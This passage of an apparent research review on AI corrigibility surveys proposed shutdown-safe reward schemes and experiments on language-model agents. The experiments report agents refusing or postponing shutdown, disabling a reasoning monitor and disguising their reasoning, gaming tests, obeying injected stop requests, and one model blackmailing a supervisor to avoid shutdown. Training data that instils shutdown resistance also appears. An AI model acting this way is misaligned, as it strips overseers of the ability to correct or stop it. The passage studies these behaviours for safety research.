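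Making the edit is the difficult part. In a warehouse simulation with an explicit variable for the button, an engineer can change one line. A planner that has learned its model from experience may represent a press in many places, including the manager's footsteps and the missing hour on its clock, and a partial edit leaves some of the motive in place. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) makes a related criticism. It argues that the 2016 approach has to leave the agent itself and the shutdown signals out of the states it considers, and that Holtman's 2020 proposal, which adds a term to cancel the expected effect of a goal update, has a similar problem.

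### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson's own method first gives the agent the power to refuse any correction without penalty. Each action now combines an ordinary action with a choice to accept or reject updates that arrive through a designated channel. An update can be a new goal or a shutdown. Because the agent can refuse without penalty, it has no reason to give up a box to jam the button.

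The second step takes away the reason to refuse. Hudson sets the discount factor to 0, so that the agent cares only about its immediate reward, and replaces that reward with a prediction:

new reward = Q(action, updates rejected) + δ, if the agent accepts updates

new reward = Q(action, updates rejected), if it rejects them

Q is the long-run return under the original goal, and δ is a small bonus. For the warehouse robot, fetching boxes directly while refusing to stop is worth 10, and jamming the button first is worth 9. With δ = 0.1, the four possible scores are:

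| | Rejects updates | Accepts updates |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches boxes directly | 10 | 10.1 |
| Jams the button first | 9 | 9.1 |

The robot fetches boxes directly and lets the overseer stop it. It still works towards the original long-run goal, because the prediction covers the whole afternoon. But it receives its reward before it acts, so later changes to its goal can't reduce that reward.

Hudson proves that this works for every goal that doesn't value its own survival for its own sake. The new goal is corrigible in his sense, meaning that guaranteeing the agent would keep its goal through such updates would never change which actions are best. Until the first update, the agent also performs exactly as well as one with the original goal. That part of the theorem assumes that an action has the same results whichever goal the agent holds, which is false if people treat the two agents differently.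 Hudson expects such differences to mostly favor the corrigible agent, because people are likely to cooperate more with it.

Hudson's proposal clearly borrows from the interruptibility results. Just as Q-learning values the next state by what the agent could do there if nobody interrupted it, Hudson's method values an action by what would follow if the agent rejected every update. Hudson also reuses the idea of an unreliable button, and suggests letting an accepted update take effect only some of the time so that the agent can learn what happens after a refusal while being trained to accept.

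Hudson notes that if an agent loses nothing by preventing an update, his transformation doesn't strictly discourage it, and he recommends building the update system so that the agent always loses at least a little by disrupting it. He also grants that an agent may block shutdown as an unintended side effect, so the frayed cable is still a problem. The robot will take the path across the cable if it saves half a box, because the prediction is higher for that path. An extension for successor agents penalizes any action that creates an incorrigible one, but somebody has to supply the list of such actions.

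His first experiment is a small grid like Off-Switch with a second interruption tile. Each tile sends a shutdown signal 90% of the time, but only one is a designated channel, and each has a button that disables it. The agent should disable the undesignated tile and accept shutdown from the other. Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods. These are the results when both tiles were active at the start:

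| Training method | Accepted the designated shutdown | Refused it | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |
| Ordinary reward | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| Refusal made impossible | 0% | 0% | 63% |

The last row is perhaps the most useful for the dispute about planners. These agents had no way to disobey a signal, so most of them learned to stop it from being sent. They used a standard actor-critic method, which has no model to plan with. This fits the view that the training objective determines whether agents interfere with the signal.

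The result for the large reward gives reason to doubt the comparison. Those agents earned 128 for a designated shutdown and 32 for reaching the goal, yet accepted shutdown only 9% of the time. An agent that maximized its reward would have accepted every time. All the agents had first trained on demonstrations in which the agent always refused, and then had 1,024 episodes to learn something else. That was probably too few for them to learn the behavior that some of the rewards favor, whereas the transformed reward arrives immediately and is quicker to learn from. In a second grid, where agents picked fruit and could accept a change of goal, the large reward and the transformation both led agents to accept well over 90% of updates.

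Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo, by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the prompt mentioned a way to disable the monitor, the models disabled it 73% of the time. With the transformed goal, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%.

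The models kept cheating in 92% of cases. The theory predicts this, because the transformation changes only the response to correction and leaves the original goal unchanged. But none of the three prompts simply told the models to leave the monitor alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the transformed goal from that of a clear instruction. Hudson thinks training on the goal would make the behavior more robust, but he leaves that to later work.

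### No preference between runs of different length

Thornley's second theorem assumed complete preferences, and his proposed repair drops that assumption. He would train agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers five boxes to four if it will run until two o'clock either way. It has no preference between stopping at two with four boxes and stopping at five with twenty, and it would still have none if one of the options were slightly better. When it fully controls how long it runs, it picks a length at random and then does the best it can with that length.

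Real agents seldom have such control, since other people may switch them off at any time. For these situations, Thornley derives a further condition, Neutrality, from the first condition and some others. A neutral agent compares two options separately for each possible run length. If both options allow the same lengths, and one option is at least as good for every length and better for at least one, the agent chooses that option, regardless of how probable each length is.

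An example from a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, an experimental paper on the proposal, shows the difference. An AI system is drafting a speech for a mayor. There is a 60% chance of an early shutdown, in which case the draft will score 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, in which case it will score 9. By spending some time on it, the system can cut the chance of an early shutdown to 30%, but its draft will then score 3 or 8. The expected scores are

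leaving the chances alone: 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.0

changing them: 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 8 = 6.5

A system that maximizes its expected score changes the chances of early and late shutdown. A neutral system compares the scores separately for each shutdown time. It leaves the chances alone because doing so scores 4 rather than 3 if shutdown is early, and 9 rather than 8 if it is late.

Like the interruptible learner, the neutral agent places no value on avoiding a stop, but it can prepare for one, which the learner cannot. Among the runs that end at two o'clock, it may well prefer those in which it has put its boxes down safely.

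Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a reward function, called DReST, to train agents in this way. The agent plays a series of rounds in grids that look identical to it. In round *i*, it receives for a coin of value *c*

reward = λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here *k* is the number of available lengths, *n* is how often the agent has already chosen its present length in this series, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ lies between 0 and 1. Dividing by *m* gives the best short run and the best long run the same reward. The power of λ then reduces the reward for a length the more the agent repeats it. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that always chooses the long run and plays it perfectly averages about 0.5 per round over 32 rounds. An agent that flips a coin between the lengths and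 plays both perfectly averages slightly more than 1.

The 2024 work used agents with lookup tables. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) used neural networks, trained with PPO and A2C, and language models. Its grids contain coins and a button that postpones shutdown. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always makes the same choice and 1 if it splits evenly between two. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it has chosen. In grids the agents hadn't seen before, those trained with an ordinary reward had a neutrality of 0 and a usefulness of 0.67 (PPO) or 0.64 (A2C). With DReST, neutrality rose to 0.75 (PPO) and 0.77 (A2C), and usefulness to 0.74 for both. A neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21, which is still some way from even.

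The DReST agents' gain in usefulness surprised the researchers. Ordinary agents did better on the training grids, and the DReST agents probably gained because their random choices kept them from fitting those grids too closely. This side effect is welcome, but other ways of adding randomness might also produce it.

The language-model experiments are a harder test, because the models were trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain and then faced uncertain ones, as in the mayor's speech example. The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training lowered the average probability of paying to influence shutdown from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The share of prompts on which this was the model's most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less.

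Whether that is good enough depends on how the model picks its answers. If it always gives its most likely answer, it almost never accepts a worse result to influence shutdown. If it samples from its probabilities, Qwen still does so about three times in ten, although Neutrality requires that it never does. Llama also overgeneralized and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the result for every length. All of these tests were multiple-choice questions about described situations, and the answers had no consequences for the model.

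### What neutrality costs

Thorstad objects that usefulness in this special sense hides a loss of performance. He compares the neutral agent to a man who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he'll be richer if he doesn't pay. The man overlooks that paying affects whether he goes to jail. Similarly, the neutral agent does its best for each length of run but overlooks that it could choose a better length.

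Suppose a short run offers 2 coins, and pressing a delay button gives a long run that offers 4. An ordinary agent collects 4 coins, and a neutral agent that chooses each run half the time collects 3 on average, yet both score a perfect 1 for usefulness. If the long run offers 100 coins, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the neutral agent averages 51. Thorstad points out that adding coins to the long run can make the loss arbitrarily large, though with two lengths and an even split it never exceeds half of what the ordinary agent collects.

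Defenders of the proposal have a partial answer. The choice of measure in DReST was deliberate, because an agent that reliably prefers the longer run may resist shutdown. The coin flip also applies only when the agent determines how long it runs. When every length has some probability whatever the agent does, Neutrality applies, and the loss may be small. On the mayor's speech, the neutral system gives up half a point out of 6.5. If the mayor's staff want the longer run, they can grant it themselves.

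But the loss isn't always small, even in uncertain situations. Suppose the warehouse robot fetches a box every ten minutes and its battery will probably last another hour. If it spends ten minutes charging, it will probably last eight hours. For a run of any given length, charging means fetching one fewer box, so a neutral robot doesn't charge, and it fetches about 6 boxes instead of about 47. Designers could avoid this case by counting only an overseer's stop as the end of a run, but they would have to notice the problem first. Thornley argues that neutral agents can be useful in the ordinary sense. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves testing that claim experimentally to future work, so nobody has measured the loss yet.

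Hudson adds the objection that the proposal treats a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as though it were certain, because Neutrality ignores probabilities. Suppose an action is useless if the command works and helpful in the one case in a million where it fails. A neutral agent takes that action, even if the overseer would much rather it did nothing after the command.

The proposal is meant as a safeguard for agents that have learned the wrong goals, so it also has to work when training is imperfect. If neutrality were as hard to instil as good goals, it would be a poor safeguard. Thornley expects it to be easier, because the length of a run is easy to observe and reward accurately, while it is much harder to judge whether an agent has served people well. That seems plausible, but the experiments so far don't compare the two.

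### Agents that seek shutdown

Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson go further and propose giving an agent the final goal of being shut down, with useful work as the means to it. People would control the switch and use it once the work is done. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown. The proposal's weakness already appears in an earlier model that penalizes the agent for everything except shutdown. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) observes that this agent shuts itself down at once if it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful. Designers must therefore keep the switch out of its reach, but then the agent might do harm to make people press it, a danger that Soares and colleagues described.

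### Obedience ranked above the task

None of these proposals gives the agent a direct reason to protect the button. Nayebi builds one into the goal. He splits the reward into five parts and ranks them:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for the human's decision, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for any change in how likely the off switch is to work.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise.
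4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the agent could achieve a range of other objectives.
5. The task itself, with a value between −B and B.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of the five, and the weights α₁ to α₅ are far enough apart that a lower part can't outweigh deference. The condition for this is

α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + B × α₅

If the task is worth between −10 and 10 points and has a weight of 1, the weights 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions in the easiest case. An agent that acts without permission then loses 86 points for deference. It can gain at most 85 points by acting (44 for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 20 for the task), so it waits for permission however good its plan is.

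Nayebi proves that in a single round of the off-switch game, even when neither side sees the whole situation, every optimal policy waits for the human, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and otherwise pursues the task. This holds however badly the human chooses, whereas the uncertain robot waits only for a competent overseer. The drawback is that the self-driving car with a toddler on board would wait for the toddler. Nayebi also shows that this kind of obedience neither implies benefit to the human nor follows from it, and he needs Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution to get from obedience to benefit.

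The switch-access part stops the robot from cutting the cable. However, its formula penalizes changes in the chance that the switch works according to their size, regardless of direction. A robot that finds the cable already cut and mends it raises that chance from 0 to 1, and loses as many points as it would for cutting an intact cable. The robot could truthfully report the fault, but none of the five parts rewards it for doing so, so it still falls short of the repair requirement in the 2015 paper.

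For agents that have learned the five parts imperfectly, Nayebi gives a bound on the probability of a failure in one round:

probability of failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × model error)

The constant C depends on the gaps between the weights and is about 2.3 for the weights above. The model error is the largest mistake in the total score over all possible histories, so a mistake of 0.05 points, on a scale that runs to about 100, allows a failure rate of up to 47%. Wider gaps make C smaller, but a larger weight also magnifies any error in the part it multiplies. A neural network's worst error over all possible histories is very hard to measure, and adversaries would look for the histories where the error is largest. A further theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to agents that create copies of themselves, with a bound that also depends on the errors.

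Nayebi also considers hacked agents, and proves that no procedure can decide, for every possible modified agent, whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. No program can do this. For example, a hacked robot could run some unknown program and cut the cable if that program ever finishes. Deciding whether the robot will stay safe forever would require deciding whether the program halts, which is impossible in general.

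The result covers arbitrary code and an unlimited future, but Nayebi shows that an auditor can certify safety for a fixed number of steps in a reasonable amount of computing time. For a warehouse, a certificate that covers the next shift may be enough if somebody renews it before the shift ends and checks that nobody has changed the code in between. The certificate would still be only as good as the five learned parts. As Nayebi says, the remaining difficulty is the ordinary machine learning problem of gathering data that covers the situations the agent will meet.

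## What language-model agents do when told to stop

Many of the agents that people now need to stop are language models that edit files and run commands. The 2016 theorems don't describe them directly, because their training usually relies on policy gradients, which the proofs don't cover, and a stop instruction reaches them as text. If such an agent carries on after someone tells it to stop, there are at least three possible explanations. It may have a training bias, a habit learned in training that doesn't depend on what it now expects to happen. It may be making a planned response, in which it predicts the shutdown and acts to avoid what it would lose. Or it may face an instruction conflict, in which people have told it both to finish a task and to stop, without making clear which matters more.

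Orseau and Armstrong worked on one kind of training bias, and Soares and colleagues worry about planned responses. An instruction conflict is a separate problem that better wording may be enough to fix.

### Stop requests in the middle of recorded work

The largest recent test comes from Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, in *ShutdownMod* (October 2026). They cut off a recording of an agent at work at some point and add a request to shut down. They then show the result to the model under test and record its reply.

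The model can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature to see whether the trusted operator sent it. A reply counts as non-compliant if the model postpones or refuses the shutdown, or proposes more work on the task. The test software blocks any work the model proposes, so the results show what the model would try to do next.

The recordings come from three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs in real software, Terminal-Bench 2 contains tasks for the command line, and SWE-chat contains developers' own sessions with a coding agent. Biyani and colleagues used 50 tasks or sessions from each, six versions of the request and ten positions in each recording. With seven models, that makes 63,000 planned tests. These are the percentages of non-compliant replies:

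| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2 | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All seven models date from 2026, although OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since announced newer ones. The four models at the bottom of the table almost never carried on working. But a low rate of non-compliance doesn't mean that a model always stopped, because Biyani and colleagues separately count replies in which the model neither stopped nor did any work. On Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 had no non-compliant replies but gave a valid stop command only 93.9% of the time, and DeepSeek gave one only 71.5% of the time.

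### What the signature check changes

A coding agent should not obey every message that tells it to stop, since an attacker could plant one in a file. Biyani and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test without the signature check, in which the agent could not tell who had sent the request. They also hid 32 stop requests per model in data that the agent read during its task, and the right response to these was to carry on.

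For Terminal-Bench, the results were:

| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without signature check | Wrongly obeyed a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
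| Fable 5 | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The first two columns of figures count every reply without a valid stop command, so they are comparable. *ShutdownMod* reports that Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23%, but it leaves empty and malformed replies out of the first figure and includes them in the second. When both figures include those replies, the rise is from 6.1% to 23.0%, which is still large. DeepSeek's figure fell, perhaps because it had trouble with the more complicated reply format.

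Gemini rarely failed to stop, but it also obeyed most of the hidden requests. Qwen ignored all the hidden requests and nearly half of the genuine ones. So without a signature check, an agent may stop often partly because it will obey any text that looks like an order. Corrigibility requires an agent to accept correction from the people entitled to give it, so an agent that anyone can switch off isn't corrigible either.

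### The reasons the models gave

Another language model sorted the non-compliant replies by the reason the agents gave. On Terminal-Bench, agents called the request suspicious in 39% of these replies, put the task first in 22% and gave no reason in 24%. On SWE-bench, they gave no reason in 52%. Biyani and colleagues caution that a stated reason doesn't establish why an agent failed to comply.

The agents' reasons for not complying varied with the request. One version reported a production incident, in which a live service was down and needed the agent's resources. On Terminal-Bench, agents called this version suspicious in 71% of their non-compliant replies to it. Most of the doubts about authenticity there came from Qwen, which seldom checked the signature in those cases. Another version announced a scheduled shutdown, and in 48% of their non-compliant replies to it, agents put the task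 first, which is a different problem from doubting the message.

In 61% of the non-compliant replies on SWE-chat, models checked the signature, learned that the request to stop was genuine, and still didn't stop. In a similar case on SWE-bench, Kimi postponed a scheduled shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". Kimi seems to have weighed its unfinished task against the order, which fits both a planned response and an instruction conflict.

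Other failures were probably mistakes. Qwen failed to comply with 18% of the plain requests to stop on SWE-chat, its highest failure rate there. But across all models, in 46% of the failures on that request with a usable label, the model agreed to stop and then used the command for postponing. Kimi read a warning about its token budget, the amount of text it may process, as a deadline. It wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix", despite the request to stop.

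The request that cancelled the task produced the fewest failures in all three collections, with failure rates of 0.5% on SWE-bench, 1.1% on Terminal-Bench and 0.3% on SWE-chat. The rates for the scheduled shutdown were 1.0%, 6.4% and 1.2%. Cancelling a task removes most of an agent's reason to finish it but doesn't weaken any reason to keep running, so the lower rates suggest that unfinished work accounts for much of the resistance. This evidence is weak because the six requests also differ in other ways. Without the signature check, an emergency halt from a human overseer produced even fewer failures than a cancelled task.

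The timing of the request also mattered. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% for requests near the start of a recording to 1.2% for those near the end, and DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. Replies that the work was nearly done also became more common. On Terminal-Bench, however, Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mostly because it called fewer requests suspicious.

### How far these rates apply

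*ShutdownMod* measures what an agent does once a request arrives. It doesn't give the agent a chance to prevent the request, so an agent that would manipulate its operator into never asking could still score as fully compliant. Thornley's first theorem is about that kind of prevention, so neither the low rates nor the failures are evidence for or against it. The models were also pursuing goals they had just been given, while Soares and colleagues worry most about a mistaken goal that an agent acquired in training.

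A model may also behave better if it recognizes a test. Two other language models rated how much each transcript looked like an evaluation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench transcripts scored about 0.95 and 0.98. The SWE-chat sessions scored 0.43 before the request and 0.79 after it, so the request made them look more like tests. Real transcripts from a separate collection scored 0.81 with the same judges, close to the SWE-chat score after the request, which makes the SWE-chat results the more realistic ones. The ratings can't show whether the models under test recognized that they were being tested.

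Results from these seven models may not carry over to others, even from the same developer. In another run without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues sent a plain request to stop to 19 models, once in each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. Anthropic's Opus 5 complied every time, while its Sonnet 5 failed to comply 44% of the time and a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, failed 78% of the time. Fifteen of the 19 models failed 10% of the time or less. A model that complies in all 50 independent tests could still have a true failure rate of nearly 6%.

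Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties and that Anthropic judged the alignment risk from Fable 5 to be very low. These self-assessments are consistent with both models' good results in *ShutdownMod*, but they cover alignment in general and can't replace a measured rate of compliance with shutdown requests.

### Arithmetic with a shutdown notice

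An earlier experiment did let models interfere with their own shutdown. In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would start a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

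Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they specified that Grok 4 should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. When they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, the rate fell to 2%.

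All three models came out in 2025 and have successors. In *ShutdownMod*, later models from the same families, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6, almost always stopped when a signature check was available. That may be an improvement, but the two experiments can't establish one because Schlatter and colleagues counted successful interference with a shutdown, while Biyani and colleagues counted replies to a request.

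Thorstad argues that Grok 4 accounts for most of the trouble and that the results for the other twelve models might well be evidence against widespread resistance. This is fair for the runs with an explicit instruction, but in the runs without one, three models from two developers interfered with shutdown about nine times out of ten. Thorstad also points out that the models had no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt their work. No human had explained why it was happening, and carrying on harmed nobody.

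### Whether clearer instructions settle the question

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 Google DeepMind post by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes a similar experiment that began with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a current model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda used a stricter measure than Schlatter and colleagues. They counted anything except an immediate request for the next task as a failure, even saving work before the shutdown, so their rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

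They ran 1,000 episodes with each set of instructions, and Gemini complied this often:

- With no advance instruction about shutdown, it complied in 7% of episodes.
- With a warning that it might receive a shutdown message and should comply, it complied in 84%.
- With a clear statement that shutdown took priority over everything else, it complied in 100%.
- With the same statement, and a warning that someone would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one, it still complied in 100%.

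The clear instructions also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 samples. Besides ranking the two orders, the instructions told the model to keep asking for the next task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added this because Gemini had sometimes failed when it interpreted accepting the shutdown as doing nothing. They also tested the clarified prompts from Schlatter's group in their own set-up, where those prompts worked less well than theirs. A small difference in wording can therefore change the result a great deal.

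Gemini's written reasoning supports the explanation that conflicting instructions caused its failures to comply. In every failure after the advance warning, it wrote that it had to find a way to finish its main task or at least avoid losing its progress. In 33% of the failures in the original version, and 89% of the much rarer failures after the warning, it also wrote that dealing with the shutdown message might be the real challenge.

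In a control experiment, Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked for the shutdown only after each model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. This is good evidence against a strong drive to keep running for its own sake, because such a drive wouldn't disappear when the maths was done.

But the control can't distinguish an instruction conflict from a planned response. The second warehouse robot jammed its button because it expected to fetch more boxes. Once it has fetched them all, continuing is worth no more to it than shutdown, so it has no reason to touch the button. It would pass the control experiment but jam the button again the next morning, when it has more boxes to fetch.

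A commenter on the post makes the related objection that the worrying part is the model working out that shutdown would stop it from finishing and acting on that conclusion. The commenter argues that an explicit order may outweigh this reasoning without removing it, and that nobody can write an order against every harmful action that happens to be useful for a task. A reply in the same thread grants that the model may reason this way about its current task, but denies that the experiment provides evidence that training has produced a general tendency to preserve itself in any situation.

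The reply is right about what the experiment supports, but Thornley's theorems require only that an agent prefer the future in which it keeps running, not that it have a general tendency of that kind. A half-finished list of maths problems can give it that preference. The practical difference is how easily people can remove the preference, and a few clear sentences were enough to remove it in these models.

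A different experiment gives more direct evidence of planning. As Thorstad recounts, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. Claude 4 blackmailed the supervisor to get the shutdown cancelled. It was responding to a shutdown it had predicted, since nobody had yet ordered it to stop. The case shows that a language model from 2025 could respond this way, but a single invented scenario provides little evidence of how often such behavior occurs in ordinary use.

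### A good score for the wrong reason

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, June 2026) tested language models on text versions of the environments in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. One was the Off-Switch grid, in which a robot can take a short path past an interruption or a longer path over a button that disables the interruption. The prompt showed the grid and listed the possible moves, but didn't explain the symbols or the goal. Each model played a total of 100 episodes across five random seeds, with at most 50 steps per episode.

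The environment's safety score, which the model never sees, is based on the episodes without an interruption and has a maximum of about 42. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a 2025 model, averaged 41.27. A model that went over the button every time would have scored at most 38, so Qwen3-235B-Thinking must usually have stayed off it.

However, when Çağatan and Zhao read the model's output, they found that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to collect. It walked onto the tile, and when the interruption ended the episode, it interpreted this as picking up the item. Because it had not identified the interruption, it did not resist it. It might have chosen the other path if someone had explained the symbols.

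The low scores are just as hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini averaged −45.92. An agent that never reaches the goal loses 1 point on each of its 50 steps and ends on −50, so this model usually failed to reach the goal. Its score is therefore very weak evidence of how it would treat an off switch that it understood.

The experiment doesn't test whether interruptions bias training either. Çağatan and Zhao trained some smaller models by reinforcement learning, but on four environments other than the interruptibility task. The closest was Absent Supervisor, where taking a shortcut loses visible points only while a supervisor is present, although the designers always object to it. After training, the largest model scored about 40 by the visible reward and about 25 by the hidden one. The gap arises because the visible reward omits part of what the designers want, so a learning rule that ignored interruptions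 wouldn't close it.

Gallego gave the models a description of how the Off-Switch grid worked, which makes their choices easier to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model, took the longer path that crosses the button even when a fixed prompt told it only to reach the target efficiently. Its weights didn't change during the experiment, and with the fixed prompt it carried nothing over between attempts, so interruptions in the experiment can't have taught it to use the button. Either it planned the detour from the description, or it already had some general habit, such as pressing buttons in games.

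After warnings about the button, Sonnet left it alone, but its new rule was "avoid cell B: it is a dangerous hazard. Cell I is safe", where B is the button and I is the interruption tile. The rule protects the off switch in this grid because it treats the switch as a danger to the model. A model with that rule would have no reason to repair a broken switch and might avoid one it ought to test.

### Resistance as a side effect of training

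A model can acquire a tendency to resist shutdown without ever being interrupted. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built an automated search for small training sets that look ordinary but cause an unrelated change in behavior. The search covered eight kinds of behavior, including resistance to shutdown, and produced 6,575 sets of about 150 questions and answers each. It used a small model, but many of the sets also affected models of other sizes and from other families.

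Machine learning researchers who looked at a sample of these sets correctly predicted a side effect in 63% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Developers therefore can't rely on reading their training data to find such a bias.

Ye and colleagues searched for data with these effects, so the size of their collection doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them by accident. They do cite an accidental case, in which Anthropic found that a set of business-skills data had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest. Their own tests measured what models write in answer to questions, and a model that writes about resisting shutdown may still stop when it is working as an agent.

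Safe Sarsa, from the 2016 paper, avoids training bias by leaving the forced action out of the update. This method doesn't apply if the bias comes from 150 harmless-looking answers, because none of them is a forced action.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

The published experiments mostly vary the wording of the request. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would also have to vary what the agent expects and how it was trained. The explanations lead to different predictions:

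| Change to the experiment | Training bias | Planned response | Instruction conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent expects shutdown with a probability of 1%, not 50% | Little change | Resistance stops if it costs more than it saves | Little change |
| The prompt clearly puts stopping above the task | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops if the agent gives enough weight to the instruction | Resistance stops |
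| The agent has already finished the task | Resistance may continue | Resistance stops, unless the agent has other goals | Resistance stops |
| Developers remove the cause from the training data | Resistance falls | Little change | Little change |

The Off-Switch grid suits the first comparison well. At the original 50% chance of interruption, the short path is worth −29 on average and the path over the button is worth 38, so a planner uses the button. At 1%, the short path is worth 0.99 × 42 + 0.01 × (−100) = 40.6, so a planner leaves the button alone. Researchers could give a model the same description with different probabilities and see whether its choice changes near 3%, where the two paths are worth the same. A model that presses buttons out of habit would press this one at any probability. They would first have to check that the model understands the symbols, which would exclude the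 case of Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

To test for a bias from interruptions, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks and interrupt only one of them, always in the same kind of situation. They would then tell both copies, truthfully, that no more interruptions will come. If the interrupted copy still avoids that situation more often than the other, it has the kind of lasting bias that Orseau and Armstrong describe. A third copy, interrupted equally often but at random times, would show whether the bias depends on the situation or only on the number of interruptions. The copies would need similar amounts of uninterrupted practice, because otherwise one might avoid a situation only because it had learned less about it.

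It is harder to tell whether a model's resistance is planned or comes from conflicting instructions, because a model can adopt an instruction as its goal and then plan to achieve it. In a better test, researchers would give the model its goal through training instead of the prompt, then clearly tell it to stop. If it still resisted, conflicting instructions in the prompt couldn't be the reason. Biyani and colleagues propose a version of this test using models deliberately trained to have bad goals. They also suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, so that an agent could interfere with it before anyone asks the agent to stop. If researchers also varied the probability of shutdown, that design would directly measure the incentive in Thornley's first theorem.
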